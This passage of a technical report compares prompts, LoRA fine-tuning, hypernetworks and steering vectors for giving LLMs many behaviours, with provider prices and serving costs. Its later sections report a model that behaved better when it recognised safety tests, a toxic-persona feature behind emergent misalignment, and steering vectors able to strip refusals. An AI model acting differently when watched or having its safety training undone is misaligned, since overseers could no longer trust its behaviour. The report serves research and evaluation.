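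One of their examples also shows that the score leaves out truthfulness. The concept was numerical references, and the user asked why stars are hard to see from a city. The steered answer said that, according to a US government agency, 181,000 artificial lights illuminate the night sky, and it added a figure of $1,200 in damage to the environment. The judge scored this answer 1.2 and the prompted answer, which contained no such numbers, 0. An operator who cares about truthfulness would prefer the prompted answer.

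FLAS makes generation 52% slower on the 2B model and 39% slower on the 9B model, because the small network runs three times for every token. Jin and colleagues expect that better software could reduce these slowdowns to 25–30% and 18–22%. In the earlier example, a cached 400-token prompt added 1.3% to the computing per token. FLAS makes a new behaviour easier to set up but slows generation, so it is poorly suited to a behaviour that applies to heavy traffic.

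### LoRA corrections from a description

A hypernetwork that outputs LoRA weights avoids this runtime overhead, since a developer can merge those weights into the model or serve them like any other LoRA. Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2025) built one in *Text-to-LoRA* that produces a complete LoRA in a single pass. They trained it on 479 language tasks, such as classifying texts and answering questions, with 128 descriptions of each. The largest version of the hypernetwork has 55 million weights.

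One version of the hypernetwork learned to reproduce existing LoRA corrections, and another learned to produce corrections that made the language model answer the training questions well. The second version did better on new tasks, averaging 66.3% against 61.8%. LoRA corrections for similar tasks did not have similar weights, so learning to reproduce them gave the hypernetwork little to generalise from.

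The table shows average accuracy on ten benchmarks of reasoning, mathematics, knowledge and coding:

| Method | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 55.8 | 73.2 |
| Task description in the prompt | 60.6 | 75.9 |
| Three worked examples in the prompt | 61.0 | 74.4 |
| One LoRA trained on all 479 tasks | 66.3 | 76.5 |
| Text-to-LoRA | 67.7 | 76.9 |

Most of the improvement on Mistral doesn't depend on the description. A single LoRA correction trained on all the tasks gains 10.5 points, and generating a separate one for each task from its description adds only 1.4. On Llama, Text-to-LoRA scores one point higher than putting the description in the prompt. Text-to-LoRA also scores below LoRA trained on each benchmark's own data (73.9% against 75.8%) on the eight benchmarks where Charakorn and colleagues compared them.

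These benchmarks measure ability, and many resemble the training tasks. One shared correction can improve all of them because they all score correctness. But alignment tasks can conflict. If one customer wants brief answers and another wants detailed ones, a shared correction can't satisfy both, so the description would have to make far more difference than it did here.

The description also has to match the task. In a version trained on nine benchmarks, new wordings of the right description averaged 72.2%, while descriptions of other tasks averaged 51.4%, worse than the unadapted model. The hypernetwork was less successful at storing existing corrections, keeping only about 65% of their performance when it had to reproduce hundreds of them.

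Text-to-LoRA's greatest advantage is how little computation it needs. Encoding a 48-token description takes about 0.03 trillion operations, compared with 4,600 trillion for the LoRA run in the cost example. Charakorn and colleagues also report that one question takes 0.86 trillion operations in total with Text-to-LoRA and 4.18 trillion with three examples in the prompt. That difference shrinks after the first question if the server caches the examples. The figures leave out training the hypernetwork, which took around ten hours in one set of runs.

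Later teams have applied the idea to code repositories and to skills for AI agents, according to *vSFT* (2026). It describes the approach as practical for anyone with a large library of behaviours, because they can store and edit the behaviours as text and create the LoRA weights only when needed.

### Automated search for better prompts

Finding good prompts for hundreds of behaviours by hand takes time, but software can do the search. *GEPA* (2025) has a language model read records of attempts at a task, describe what went wrong, and propose a revised prompt. It then tests the revision and combines lessons from the best prompts found so far.

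The prompt search improved much faster than GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, and finished with a higher score. GRPO used 24,000 attempts. The prompt search also beat MIPROv2, an earlier prompt optimiser, by 12% in accuracy on AIME-2025, a set of competition maths problems.

However, this comparison is with reinforcement learning, which itself takes a lot of compute. If each attempt took 1,000 tokens, generating 24,000 attempts with Llama 3.1 8B would take 384,000 trillion operations, over 80 times as many as the LoRA run in the cost example. A prompt search that stopped after 1,000 attempts would still take 16,000 trillion, more than three times as many as the LoRA run. Prompting therefore takes very little compute to set up only when a person writes the prompt or a language model drafts it once.

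AIME is not an alignment task either. Its answers are right or wrong, so software can score every attempt. For the railway behaviour, someone would first have to label which questions the model can answer, as they would for LoRA's training data. Using a language model as judge would avoid the labelling, but the search could then produce wording that exploits the judge's mistakes.

### Many instructions in one prompt

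An operator can combine behaviours by listing them all in the system prompt. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) tested this with style rules for Python code. When the only rule was a limit on line length, Gemini 1.5 Pro followed it 99% of the time and Claude 3.5 97%. With five more rules in the prompt, these rates fell to 20% and 2%. The models could still write working programs, so the loss was mainly in following the rules.

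*How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz et al., 2025) tests an extreme case with IFScale, a new benchmark in which a model writes a business report that has to include up to 500 given keywords. With 500 keywords, the best of the 20 models tested followed only 68% of the instructions. Models also tended to favour instructions earlier in the list. Including a keyword is much simpler than most alignment tasks, and keywords seldom conflict with one another.

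The share of instructions followed can make a long prompt look more dependable than it is. If a model follows each instruction 95% of the time and its failures are independent, it follows all of them in 60% of answers when there are ten, and in 0.6% when there are a hundred. Real failures aren't independent, but answers that follow every instruction still become rarer as instructions are added. The instructions in *AGENTIF* (2025), a benchmark for AI agents, average 1,723 words and contain about 12 constraints each. Models rarely followed the longest ones perfectly, and the paper recommends splitting such tasks into parts with shorter instructions. Splitting works for a series of steps, but it doesn't help with politeness, brevity and honesty, which all apply to every sentence.

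Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025), in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, tested sets of up to ten instructions and found that tension between them was an important cause of the decline. "Be brief" and "explain every step" conflict whether an operator writes them in a prompt or trains them into the weights. Elder and colleagues built a tool that scores the conflict in a set of instructions, which a developer could use before choosing any method. They also tried to improve compliance after the model had written its answer, which raised the rate by up to 7 percentage points with two instructions but only up to 4 with ten, where the problem was larger.

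Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence of how many rules a current model can handle. But researchers were still studying the limit in 2026. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) calls the decline a phase transition, or sudden change, in its subtitle, and *Instruction Capacity* (2026) also examines how models degrade as the load grows.

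### Adding steering vectors together

Steering vectors are easy to add, but the sum may not have the intended effect. Suppose v₁ stands for caution and v₂ for empathy. Each has length 1, and the cosine between them is 0.5, which means that they point partly in the same direction. The developer adds both at strength 1. The movement along v₁ is

(v₁ + v₂)·v₁ = 1 + 0.5 = 1.5

and the movement along v₂ is also 1.5. Both behaviours get half as much steering again as the developer chose, which may be enough to damage the text. With a cosine of −0.5, each would get only 0.5.

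For two vectors, setting both strengths to ⅔ gives a movement of exactly 1 along each. For a larger set, a developer can find the strengths by solving a system of equations, one per behaviour, provided that no vector is a combination of the others. Perpendicular vectors don't change the movement along each other, but adding them together still moves the activation further than adding one alone. The sum of 100 perpendicular vectors of length 1 has length 10, so the activation moves ten times as far as it would for a single behaviour, possibly well outside the range in which the later layers work normally.

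Real vectors overlap about as much as in the example. *ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues, 2026) computed difference-in-means vectors for five tones in Llama 3.2 3B. At layer 14, the cosine similarity was 0.46 between the casual and empathetic vectors and −0.45 between the concise and expert vectors. Vectors for different character traits also differed in length by a factor of up to 2.8 at one layer, so the longest could dominate the sum.

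Ghasemi and colleagues cite a 2024 study by van der Weij and colleagues, which found that adding vectors for several behaviours was largely unsuccessful, but that putting each vector at a different place in the model was more promising. With separate places, the vectors are not all added to the activation at the same point, but the residual stream carries an early edit forward to later layers, where it can still overlap with the next one.

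ORBIT tries to avoid the problem by rotating the activation. For each behaviour, it takes the difference in means and a second direction that captures much of the remaining variation. Together, these directions span a small subspace, and the method splits the activation into a part inside the subspace and a part outside it. It then computes how strongly the activation points against each behaviour:

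gₖ = max(0, −h·vₖ)

A behaviour that the activation already favours gets a value of zero. The method multiplies each vector by its g, adds up the results, and rotates the inside part to point in the direction of the sum. This keeps the length of the inside part the same and leaves the outside part unchanged. An optional extra push strengthens the effect where rotation alone does too little. The method edits activations at two points in every layer.

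The rotation can itself cause interference. Suppose the directions for brevity and caution are perpendicular, and the inside part of an activation measures 3 along brevity and −1 along caution. Only caution has a g above zero. Taken literally, the published pseudocode puts the whole length, about 3.2, along caution and leaves nothing along brevity.

GPT-4o mini rated the steered answers for each wanted behaviour on a scale from 0 to 10. The table gives the average gain over the unsteered model, across three models with 3 to 8 billion weights:

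| Behaviours and method | One at a time | Two at once | Three at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tones, summed vectors | 2.22 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Tones, ORBIT | 2.51 | 1.12 | 0.48 |
| Character traits, summed vectors | 1.22 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Character traits, ORBIT | 2.09 | 1.91 | 1.73 |

Summed vectors lose most of their effect once two behaviours are combined. ORBIT keeps most of its effect on traits (deception, evil, humour, empathy and sycophancy), but on tones it loses nearly as much as summed vectors do. With three tones, summed vectors score slightly higher than ORBIT on two of the three models, which contradicts the claim that ORBIT consistently outperforms the alternatives. Safety training works against some of the traits, and Ghasemi and colleagues think that a moderate edit at every layer overcomes this resistance better than a strong edit in a single place. Even so, ORBIT's average scores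 for three traits stay below 4 out of 10.

With four tones on Llama 3.1 8B, ORBIT scored 5.16 and summed vectors scored 4.64. With five tones, ORBIT scored 4.90 and summed vectors scored 4.58. The paper gives no unsteered score for these larger sets, but the unsteered model scored 5.16 with three tones, so steering may not have improved the average.

ORBIT adds little computation per token. For three behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, the rotation takes about 8 million operations per token, or 0.05% of the model's existing computation. For 100 behaviours it would take about 1.6%, far less than the 130% for 100 cached prompts. Tuning may take more resources than the rotation. Ghasemi and colleagues searched for a suitable strength for each combination of behaviours, both for summed vectors and for ORBIT's extra push. A library of 100 behaviours contains 4,950 pairs and 161,700 sets of three. If every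 combination needs its own search, the setup work grows with the number of combinations customers request rather than the number of behaviours.

### Merging LoRA corrections

Adding two LoRA corrections to the same weights is also exact as far as the arithmetic goes:

(W + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂)x = Wx + B₁A₁x + B₂A₂x

Each correction still contributes what it would have contributed alone for that input. The size of this contribution depends on the input, so two corrections for different subjects might hardly overlap, for example if one acts mostly on medical questions and the other on code. Corrections for politeness and brevity apply to every request, so both act on the same tokens. Each also changes the input to the next layer, where the other correction was trained without that change.

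Some merging methods take an average instead of a sum. The average of two corrections gives each of them half its strength, and the average of 100 gives each a hundredth. If the developer averages the thin matrices separately, the product also contains terms that no training run produced:

½(B₁ + B₂) × ½(A₁ + A₂) = ¼(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁)

Text-to-LoRA tested an average of separately trained LoRAs on Mistral 7B. The averaged LoRA scored 60.9% on the ten benchmarks, compared with 55.8% for the unadapted model and 66.3% for a single LoRA trained on all the tasks together. Averaging therefore captured about half of the gain from joint training.

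More elaborate methods choose corrections for each request or weight them differently when combining them. *LoRA on the Go* (2025) compares several. Qwen 2.5 7B on its own correctly answered 91.6% of the easier part of ARC, a set of school science questions. Most of the methods left this score almost unchanged, but LoRAHub lowered it to 22.3%. The test requires an exact match, so the merged model may have lost the answer format rather than the knowledge, though either loss would break an operator's service.

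These results show how merging affects accuracy on benchmark tasks. *LoRA on the Go* doesn't measure every behaviour before and after the merge, so we can't tell whether a model with one correction for politeness and another for admitting uncertainty is still as polite as with the first alone and as honest as with the second alone.

Training on examples of all the behaviours together is safer when the model must keep them all at once, but later additions then take a lot of computing. If a developer adds behaviours one at a time and retrains on everything each time, reaching 100 takes as much computing as 5,050 runs on one behaviour each. Training only on the new examples takes far less computing but risks weakening the earlier behaviours. Neither approach is likely to work well unless some examples show several behaviours in one answer, and someone has to write or check those examples.

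None of these studies tests a prompt, a LoRA correction and an activation edit on the same combined behaviours. Their results can't be compared directly, because the prompt experiments count the explicit rules an answer follows, the ORBIT experiments rate tones and traits, and the merging experiments measure accuracy. To find out which method degrades most slowly, researchers would need to test every method on the same set of, say, twenty behaviours, using one, five and then all twenty at once.

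### Moving a prompt into the weights or a smaller cache

An operator who has a prompt that works can keep its effect and remove most of its running cost. In prompt distillation, the model first answers a varied set of requests with the prompt in place. The developer then trains the same model, usually through LoRA, to give those answers without the prompt. Training can use the probabilities as well as the words, by reducing the difference between

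P(next token | prompt, request, answer so far)

from the original model and

P(next token | request, answer so far)

from the model in training. Nobody has to write sample answers, because the prompted model supplies them.

For Llama 3.1 8B, generating 1,000 answers of 200 tokens takes about 3,200 trillion operations, and one pass of LoRA training on them takes 6,400 trillion. By the break-even formula, a merged correction would save as much computation as these two steps use after about 46 million generated tokens, compared with a cached 400-token prompt. Replacing the 40,000-token prompt that combines 100 behaviours saves a hundred times as much per token. If training on all 100 behaviours also takes a hundred times as many answers, the merged correction breaks even after about 66 million tokens.

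The developer can also compress the prompt and leave the weights unchanged. Gisting, which Charakorn and colleagues attribute to Mu and colleagues, trains a model to condense a task description into a few prefix tokens. Ten such tokens would use 1.3 MB of cache in Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 52 MB for the full 400-token prompt, and would increase computation per token by 0.03%. Charakorn and colleagues consider gisting less flexible than LoRA because prefix tokens influence the model only through attention, a restriction that Petrov and colleagues analysed.

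Ordinary distillation needs a training run for every prompt, so a hypernetwork could be useful here too. The one in *Parametric Skills* (2026) turns the text of a skill into LoRA weights in a single pass. In the first of three training stages, the language model must reconstruct the text from those weights alone. This checks that the weights retain the information in the text, though a model that can reproduce an instruction may still fail to follow it.

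Distillation copies a prompt's failures as well as its successes, so if the model often ignores an instruction, the training answers will often ignore it too. The developer can discard those answers, but with many instructions there may be few left. At the 0.6% success rate calculated for 100 instructions, the model would have to write about 170 answers for each one that follows them all. Revising the answers before training, as Elder and colleagues do with finished answers, could save some of this work. Revision would then be needed only once for each training answer, during setup, and not for every answer the service gives.

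## What deployed services allow and charge for

Most laboratory experiments use open models, whose weights and activations researchers can read and change. A customer of a hosted service sends text to the provider's computers and gets text back. That is enough for prompting, but fine-tuning and activation edits are possible only if the provider supports them.

### What customers can change

OpenAI is withdrawing fine-tuning. It closed the service to new customers in May 2026 and, in July, to customers who had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start training jobs until 6 January 2027. By late November, OpenAI was listing training prices for only two models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, both from April 2025 and neither a current flagship.

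Other providers still offer fine-tuning, but not always for their best models. Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service that hosts models from several companies, lets customers tune Amazon's own Nova models and Meta's Llama 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3. As of July 2026, AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* listed only one Anthropic model, Claude 3 Haiku, released in March 2024. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning*, also from July, uses Gemini 3.5 Flash in its examples. Customers choose an "adapter size", which suggests that Google trains a small set of added weights, as in LoRA. Google recommends at least 100 to 500 examples, similar to the 144 in AxBench.

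Providers mostly promote fine-tuning for narrow business tasks. Anthropic's *Fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* emphasises specialised knowledge, accuracy and consistency. AWS News' *Customize Amazon Nova models with Amazon Bedrock fine-tuning* (2026) reports an example in which training raised Nova Micro's accuracy at classifying airline customers' requests from 41.4% to 97%. The training took 90 minutes and cost $2.18. Each of those requests has a correct label, so we can infer little from the example about what it would take to teach a model when to admit uncertainty.

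None of these companies lists activation edits among its paid features or customisation options. Some smaller companies have offered them. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, launched a hosted service in December 2024 that let developers turn features of Llama models up or down. Otherwise, an operator who wants to edit activations generally has to run an open model on their own or rented machines.

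### What providers charge

The table shows standard prices in November 2026, in dollars per million tokens. Cached input is text the provider already has in its cache, such as a shared system prompt. Google's prices are for its global region, where Google chooses the location of the computers.

| Provider and model | Date in 2026 | Input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra | 21 November | 8.00 | 0.40 | 40.00 |
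| OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Sol | 21 November | 2.00 | 0.10 | 10.00 |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Luna | 23 November | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.2 | 13 November | 8.00 | 0.20 | 40.00 |
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 13 November | 2.00 | 0.10 | 10.00 |
| Anthropic, Claude Haiku 5.5 | 13 November | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| Google Cloud, Gemini 4 Argon | 30 November | 2.00 | 0.10 | 10.00 |
| Google Cloud, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 30 November | 1.50 | 0.15 | 9.00 |

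OpenAI's prices for fine-tuning, also per million tokens, were:

| Model | Date in 2026 | Training | Input, tuned model | Cached input, tuned model | Output, tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 21 November | 25.00 | 3.00 | 0.75 | 12.00 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 21 November | 5.00 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 3.20 |

OpenAI charges more for a tuned model than for the original. Using a tuned GPT-4.1 costs 50% more than the original's launch price of $2 per million input tokens and $8 per million output tokens. Google Cloud charges the same for tuned and original models in its global region, but 1.5 times as much for tuned models elsewhere. Amazon adds no surcharge for a tuned Nova Micro, according to AWS News.

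These prices reflect business decisions as well as computing costs. The table lists identical prices for GPT-6.2 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, though the three models are unlikely to cost exactly the same to run. Google's price for Argon is also promotional and doubles on 1 December.

The discount for cached input varies just as much. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists cached input at 2.5%, 5% or 10% of the ordinary input price, depending on the model. OpenAI charged 10% for GPT-6 Sol in September and 5% for GPT-6.1 Sol by November, while the price of ordinary input stayed the same.

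### A bill for 50 behaviours

Suppose an operator has 50 behaviours, each with its own 400-token prompt, and receives a million requests a month, spread evenly over the behaviours. Each request has a 100-token question and gets a 200-token answer. At $2 for input, $0.10 for cached input and $10 for output, the price of both Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Sol, the questions cost $200 a month and the answers $2,000. The prompts add:

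| Prompt in each request | Charge for prompts | Monthly total |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $2,200 |
| One behaviour, 400 tokens, uncached | $800 | $3,000 |
| One behaviour, lengthened to 512 tokens, cached | $51 | $2,251 |
| All 50 behaviours, 20,000 tokens, uncached | $40,000 | $42,200 |
| All 50 behaviours, 20,000 tokens, cached | $2,000 | $4,200 |

The third row has a longer prompt because providers may refuse to cache short ones. eesel AI's *Claude Opus 5 pricing in 2026* gives a minimum of 512 tokens for Claude Opus 5, down from 1,024 and 4,096 for two earlier versions. If the same minimum applied here, a 400-token prompt would cost full price. Adding another worked example to reach 512 tokens would reduce the monthly prompt charge from $800 to $51.

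The cached figures leave out the charge for storing a prompt, which depends on how often requests arrive. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the input price to store text for five minutes and twice the input price for an hour. In this example, each behaviour gets a request every 2.2 minutes on average. If requests arrive at random, about a tenth of them come more than five minutes after the last one for the same behaviour, and the model has to process and store the prompt again. With the five-minute cache, the 512-token prompts would cost about $174 a month. The one-hour cache would almost never expire, so its total would stay close to $51. Behaviours with little traffic would benefit less from caching.

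An uncached prompt more than doubles the number of tokens the model has to process but adds only 36% to the bill. Output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens here, partly because chips are inefficient at generating text one token at a time. Providers bill reasoning as output, so the prompt would make up a smaller share of the bill for a model that reasons before it answers. With 2,000 tokens of reasoning per answer, the uncached 400-token prompts would add less than 4%.

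Putting all 50 behaviours in every request is affordable only with caching, and even then it nearly doubles the bill. It may also work poorly because models tend to miss more instructions as prompts get longer.

### Fine-tuning the same 50 behaviours

Training GPT-4.1 on all 50 behaviours would cost $180 at 144,000 tokens per behaviour, as in the earlier cost example. The surcharge for using the tuned model matters much more, because it brings the cost of a month of questions and answers to $2,700. The untuned model would cost $2,600 at its launch price with uncached 400-token prompts, so the $180 would never be recovered.

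More traffic doesn't help, because the surcharge applies to every token. For each request,

surcharge = (100 × $1 + 200 × $4) ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.0009

Uncached prompt tokens cost $2 per million, so the tuned model saves money only if it replaces a prompt of more than 450 tokens. At the launch price of $0.50 per million cached input tokens, that threshold rises to 1,800 tokens. In the earlier calculations, which had no surcharge, LoRA always became cheaper after enough tokens.

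Tuning can still save money where the tuned model costs no more to use than the base model. On Gemini 3.5 Flash in the global region, removing the uncached prompts would save $600 a month. Google Cloud lists training at $8 per million tokens for Gemini 1.5 Flash and $80 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, both older models. Even at the higher rate, training on all 50 behaviours would cost $576, which the operator would recover in about a month. Outside the global region, the surcharge would cost more than the prompts.

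These savings are small next to the cost of people's time. Checking the examples for 50 behaviours would take 600 hours, at the earlier estimate of 12 hours per behaviour. Even where fine-tuning costs more to use, an operator might choose it for quality. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal*, a customer reported tuning GPT-4.1 to play a character because a prompt and retrieved documents couldn't keep the personality consistent. This is only one customer's experience, so it is weak evidence.

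### When the provider retires the model

A fine-tuned model lasts only as long as its provider runs the base model. OpenAI will shut down GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and their tuned versions on 14 January 2027, eight days after the last date for new training jobs. The company gave three months' notice, although its stated minimum for generally available models is six. It had already scheduled the tuned versions of GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.1 nano to shut down on 23 October 2026, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*.

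Customers can't always retrain on a successor. In another forum post, *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*, a customer with a tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro in production asked Google what to do. That model was scheduled to shut down on 17 June 2026, and no Gemini 3 model was open for tuning yet. Microsoft extended training of the older GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini for existing customers, as davevoutila announced on its blog in *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (2026).

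New models can also make the savings from fine-tuning irrelevant. OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement for GPT-4.1. At Luna's prices, the million requests would cost $150 a month with uncached prompts, compared with $2,700 for the tuned GPT-4.1. The operator could reuse the prompts, unlike the tuned weights, but would need to test all 50 behaviours again because Luna might not follow the prompts as well and any reasoning would raise the bill.

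Prompts need some maintenance too. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI will close its feature for storing reusable prompts on its servers, so customers have to move the text into their own software, which is far less work than retraining 50 behaviours.

### Serving many LoRA corrections

Operators who run an open model avoid surcharges and forced model retirement, but they have to serve the behaviours themselves. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2023) built one of the first systems for this, Punica, which computes the corrections of many different LoRA models in a single GPU operation, whereas existing serving systems could batch only requests for the same correction. Punica's throughput was up to 12 times theirs, and it added about two milliseconds per token.

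Sheng and colleagues tested S-LoRA, the design described in the cost calculations, with far more corrections. On one A100, an Nvidia GPU with 80 GB of memory, it served a Llama model with 7 billion weights at about 8.0 requests per second with five corrections and 7.6 with 2,000, a drop of about 5%.

vLLM, the comparison system, handled about two requests per second with five corrections and ran out of memory with 100. It didn't support separate corrections at the time, so the S-LoRA team merged each one into a full copy of the model. The fourfold difference in speed is therefore mostly due to merging. Hugging Face's PEFT library kept the corrections separate but handled only 0.25 requests per second with 100 of them, about a thirtieth of S-LoRA's speed.

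vLLM is now a major open-source program for serving language models. It has since added support for batches with different LoRA corrections, using routines derived from Punica. An operator today gets most of the benefit without writing GPU code, but the 2023 figures are only a rough guide to speed on newer models and chips. They also assume that the corrections fit in the host computer's memory. For thousands of large corrections, loading them from disk could cause delays that these tests don't show.

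### Activation edits in serving software

Support for activation edits is less mature, although a steering vector takes far less memory than a LoRA correction. Ko and Chen (2026) write that vLLM doesn't give developers enough access to a running model's internal states for activation steering. Their plug-in, vLLM Hook, adds that access through a configuration file. Serving programs get much of their speed by fixing the sequence of GPU operations in advance, so inserting an operation between two layers can be hard even when the operation is a simple addition.

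When requests are batched, a server that edits activations must also track which ones belong to which user. vLLM combines tokens from several users into one long list before it runs the model. Suppose the first user's request contributes five tokens and the next two contribute one each. The activations at each layer then form a table of seven rows, and a vector meant for the second user must go only into row six. The assignment of rows to users changes at almost every step, as some requests finish and others arrive.

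Another plug-in, *vLLM Lens*, solves this by reading vLLM's record of where each request starts and ends. The developer attaches a steering vector to a request, and the plug-in adds it only to that request's tokens. Different users can therefore have different vectors in the same batch, as the cost calculations assumed. The plug-in sends the vectors directly to the processes that run the model, typically one per GPU (PyPI, *vLLM plugin for interacting with activations during inference*).

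Both tools are add-ons, so whenever vLLM changes, an operator has to check that they still work. *vLLM Lens* is also mainly for interpretability research, where an occasional failure matters less than in a public service.

An operator who wants the same fixed vector for every request doesn't need a plug-in. Because αv is added to the layer's output unchanged at every token, the developer can store it in the model as a bias term, a set of numbers that the layer always adds. The edit then becomes a change to the weights and needs almost no extra computation, but the operator can no longer adjust or remove it for each request, which was its main practical advantage.

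### How developers have used activation edits

The best-known public demonstration of activation editing is Golden Gate Claude. In May 2024, Anthropic researchers used a sparse autoencoder to find millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. When they turned that feature up far beyond its normal range, the model mentioned the bridge in almost every answer and sometimes claimed to be the bridge, so its answers would have scored badly for relevance on AxBench. Anthropic let the public talk to this version for about a day, as a research demonstration rather than a product.

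That October, Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic published a more useful test, *Evaluating feature steering*. They varied the strength of 29 features related to social bias in the same model. Within a moderate range, steering changed the model's answers on bias tests with little loss of ability, but beyond that range the model became less capable. Features often affected biases that their labels didn't suggest. One for awareness of gender bias, for example, also changed the model's bias about age. But a feature for neutrality reduced bias across nine social categories. The researchers called the overall results mixed, which fits SteeringSafety's later findings about side effects.

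Developers have since found a clearer use for steering in testing models before release. A model that recognises a safety test may behave better than it would in normal use. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic's researchers suppressed activations associated with noticing that a situation was artificial, then repeated some of the tests. Misbehaviour increased with some of the steering vectors they used. This suggests that the model had behaved well partly because it recognised the tests, although side effects of the steering could have contributed to the increase.

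In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used steering to study emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow narrow fine-tuning. They found a feature in GPT-4o that was active in misaligned models and seemed to represent a toxic character. Turning it up made a normal model misaligned, and turning it down made a misaligned model behave better. A test like this can show what causes a problem even if the developer then fixes it by further training.

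Activation edits can also be applied only during training, so that the finished service runs without them. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues steered models towards an unwanted trait while fine-tuning them on data that would otherwise have taught it. Because the vector already supplied the trait, training changed the weights less to produce it. With the vector removed after training, the models showed less of the trait than they would have after ordinary fine-tuning.

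In these uses, a tester can discard incoherent answers and try another edit strength, whereas a public service would show those answers to its users. Companies do use activations to monitor their products. Kramár and colleagues (2026) describe probes that read Gemini's activations to detect misuse, and report that their work informed a deployment in Google's public services. Reading activations can't damage the text of an answer, so it is much easier to justify than changing them. No major developer has documented using activation edits for everyday control of a public model, though one could do so without announcing it.

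### Arguments about using edits in products

Wu argues for activation edits because they resist users who try to override instructions, and his team's experiments support this. An operator who runs an open model with many hostile users therefore has a good reason to try an edit. Ko and Chen argue more broadly that serving software should support popular methods for detecting attacks and adjusting answers. Turner and colleagues valued being able to vary a behaviour's strength continuously, which suits a product where users choose, for instance, how formal the answers are.

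Cost is a weaker argument, as Wu also pointed out. In the example bill, replacing a cached prompt for one behaviour with a vector could save at most $51 out of $2,251. A vector that replaced all 50 prompts could save $2,000, but summed vectors lost most of their effect when only two or three behaviours were combined.

Jørgensen and Hansen see steering with sparse autoencoder features as mainly useful for research. A company that owns the weights can instead put the same effort into better training examples and build the behaviour into the model, which then needs no special serving software. The case for training is strongest for stable behaviours that every user should get, and weaker when the examples might teach something unintended or when the operator has to switch a behaviour on and off quickly.

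Providers of closed models have a further reason not to accept customers' steering vectors, which is that customers could use them to undo safety training. Siu and colleagues found that steering was most effective at removing refusals. Fine-tuning carries the same risk, as Qi and colleagues showed, but a provider can inspect the training data. A steering vector has no readable content, so the provider could judge it only by testing the steered model. A safer option would be a fixed menu of vectors that the provider has already tested, with limits on their strength. Customers could then adjust tone or caution but not add behaviours of their own.
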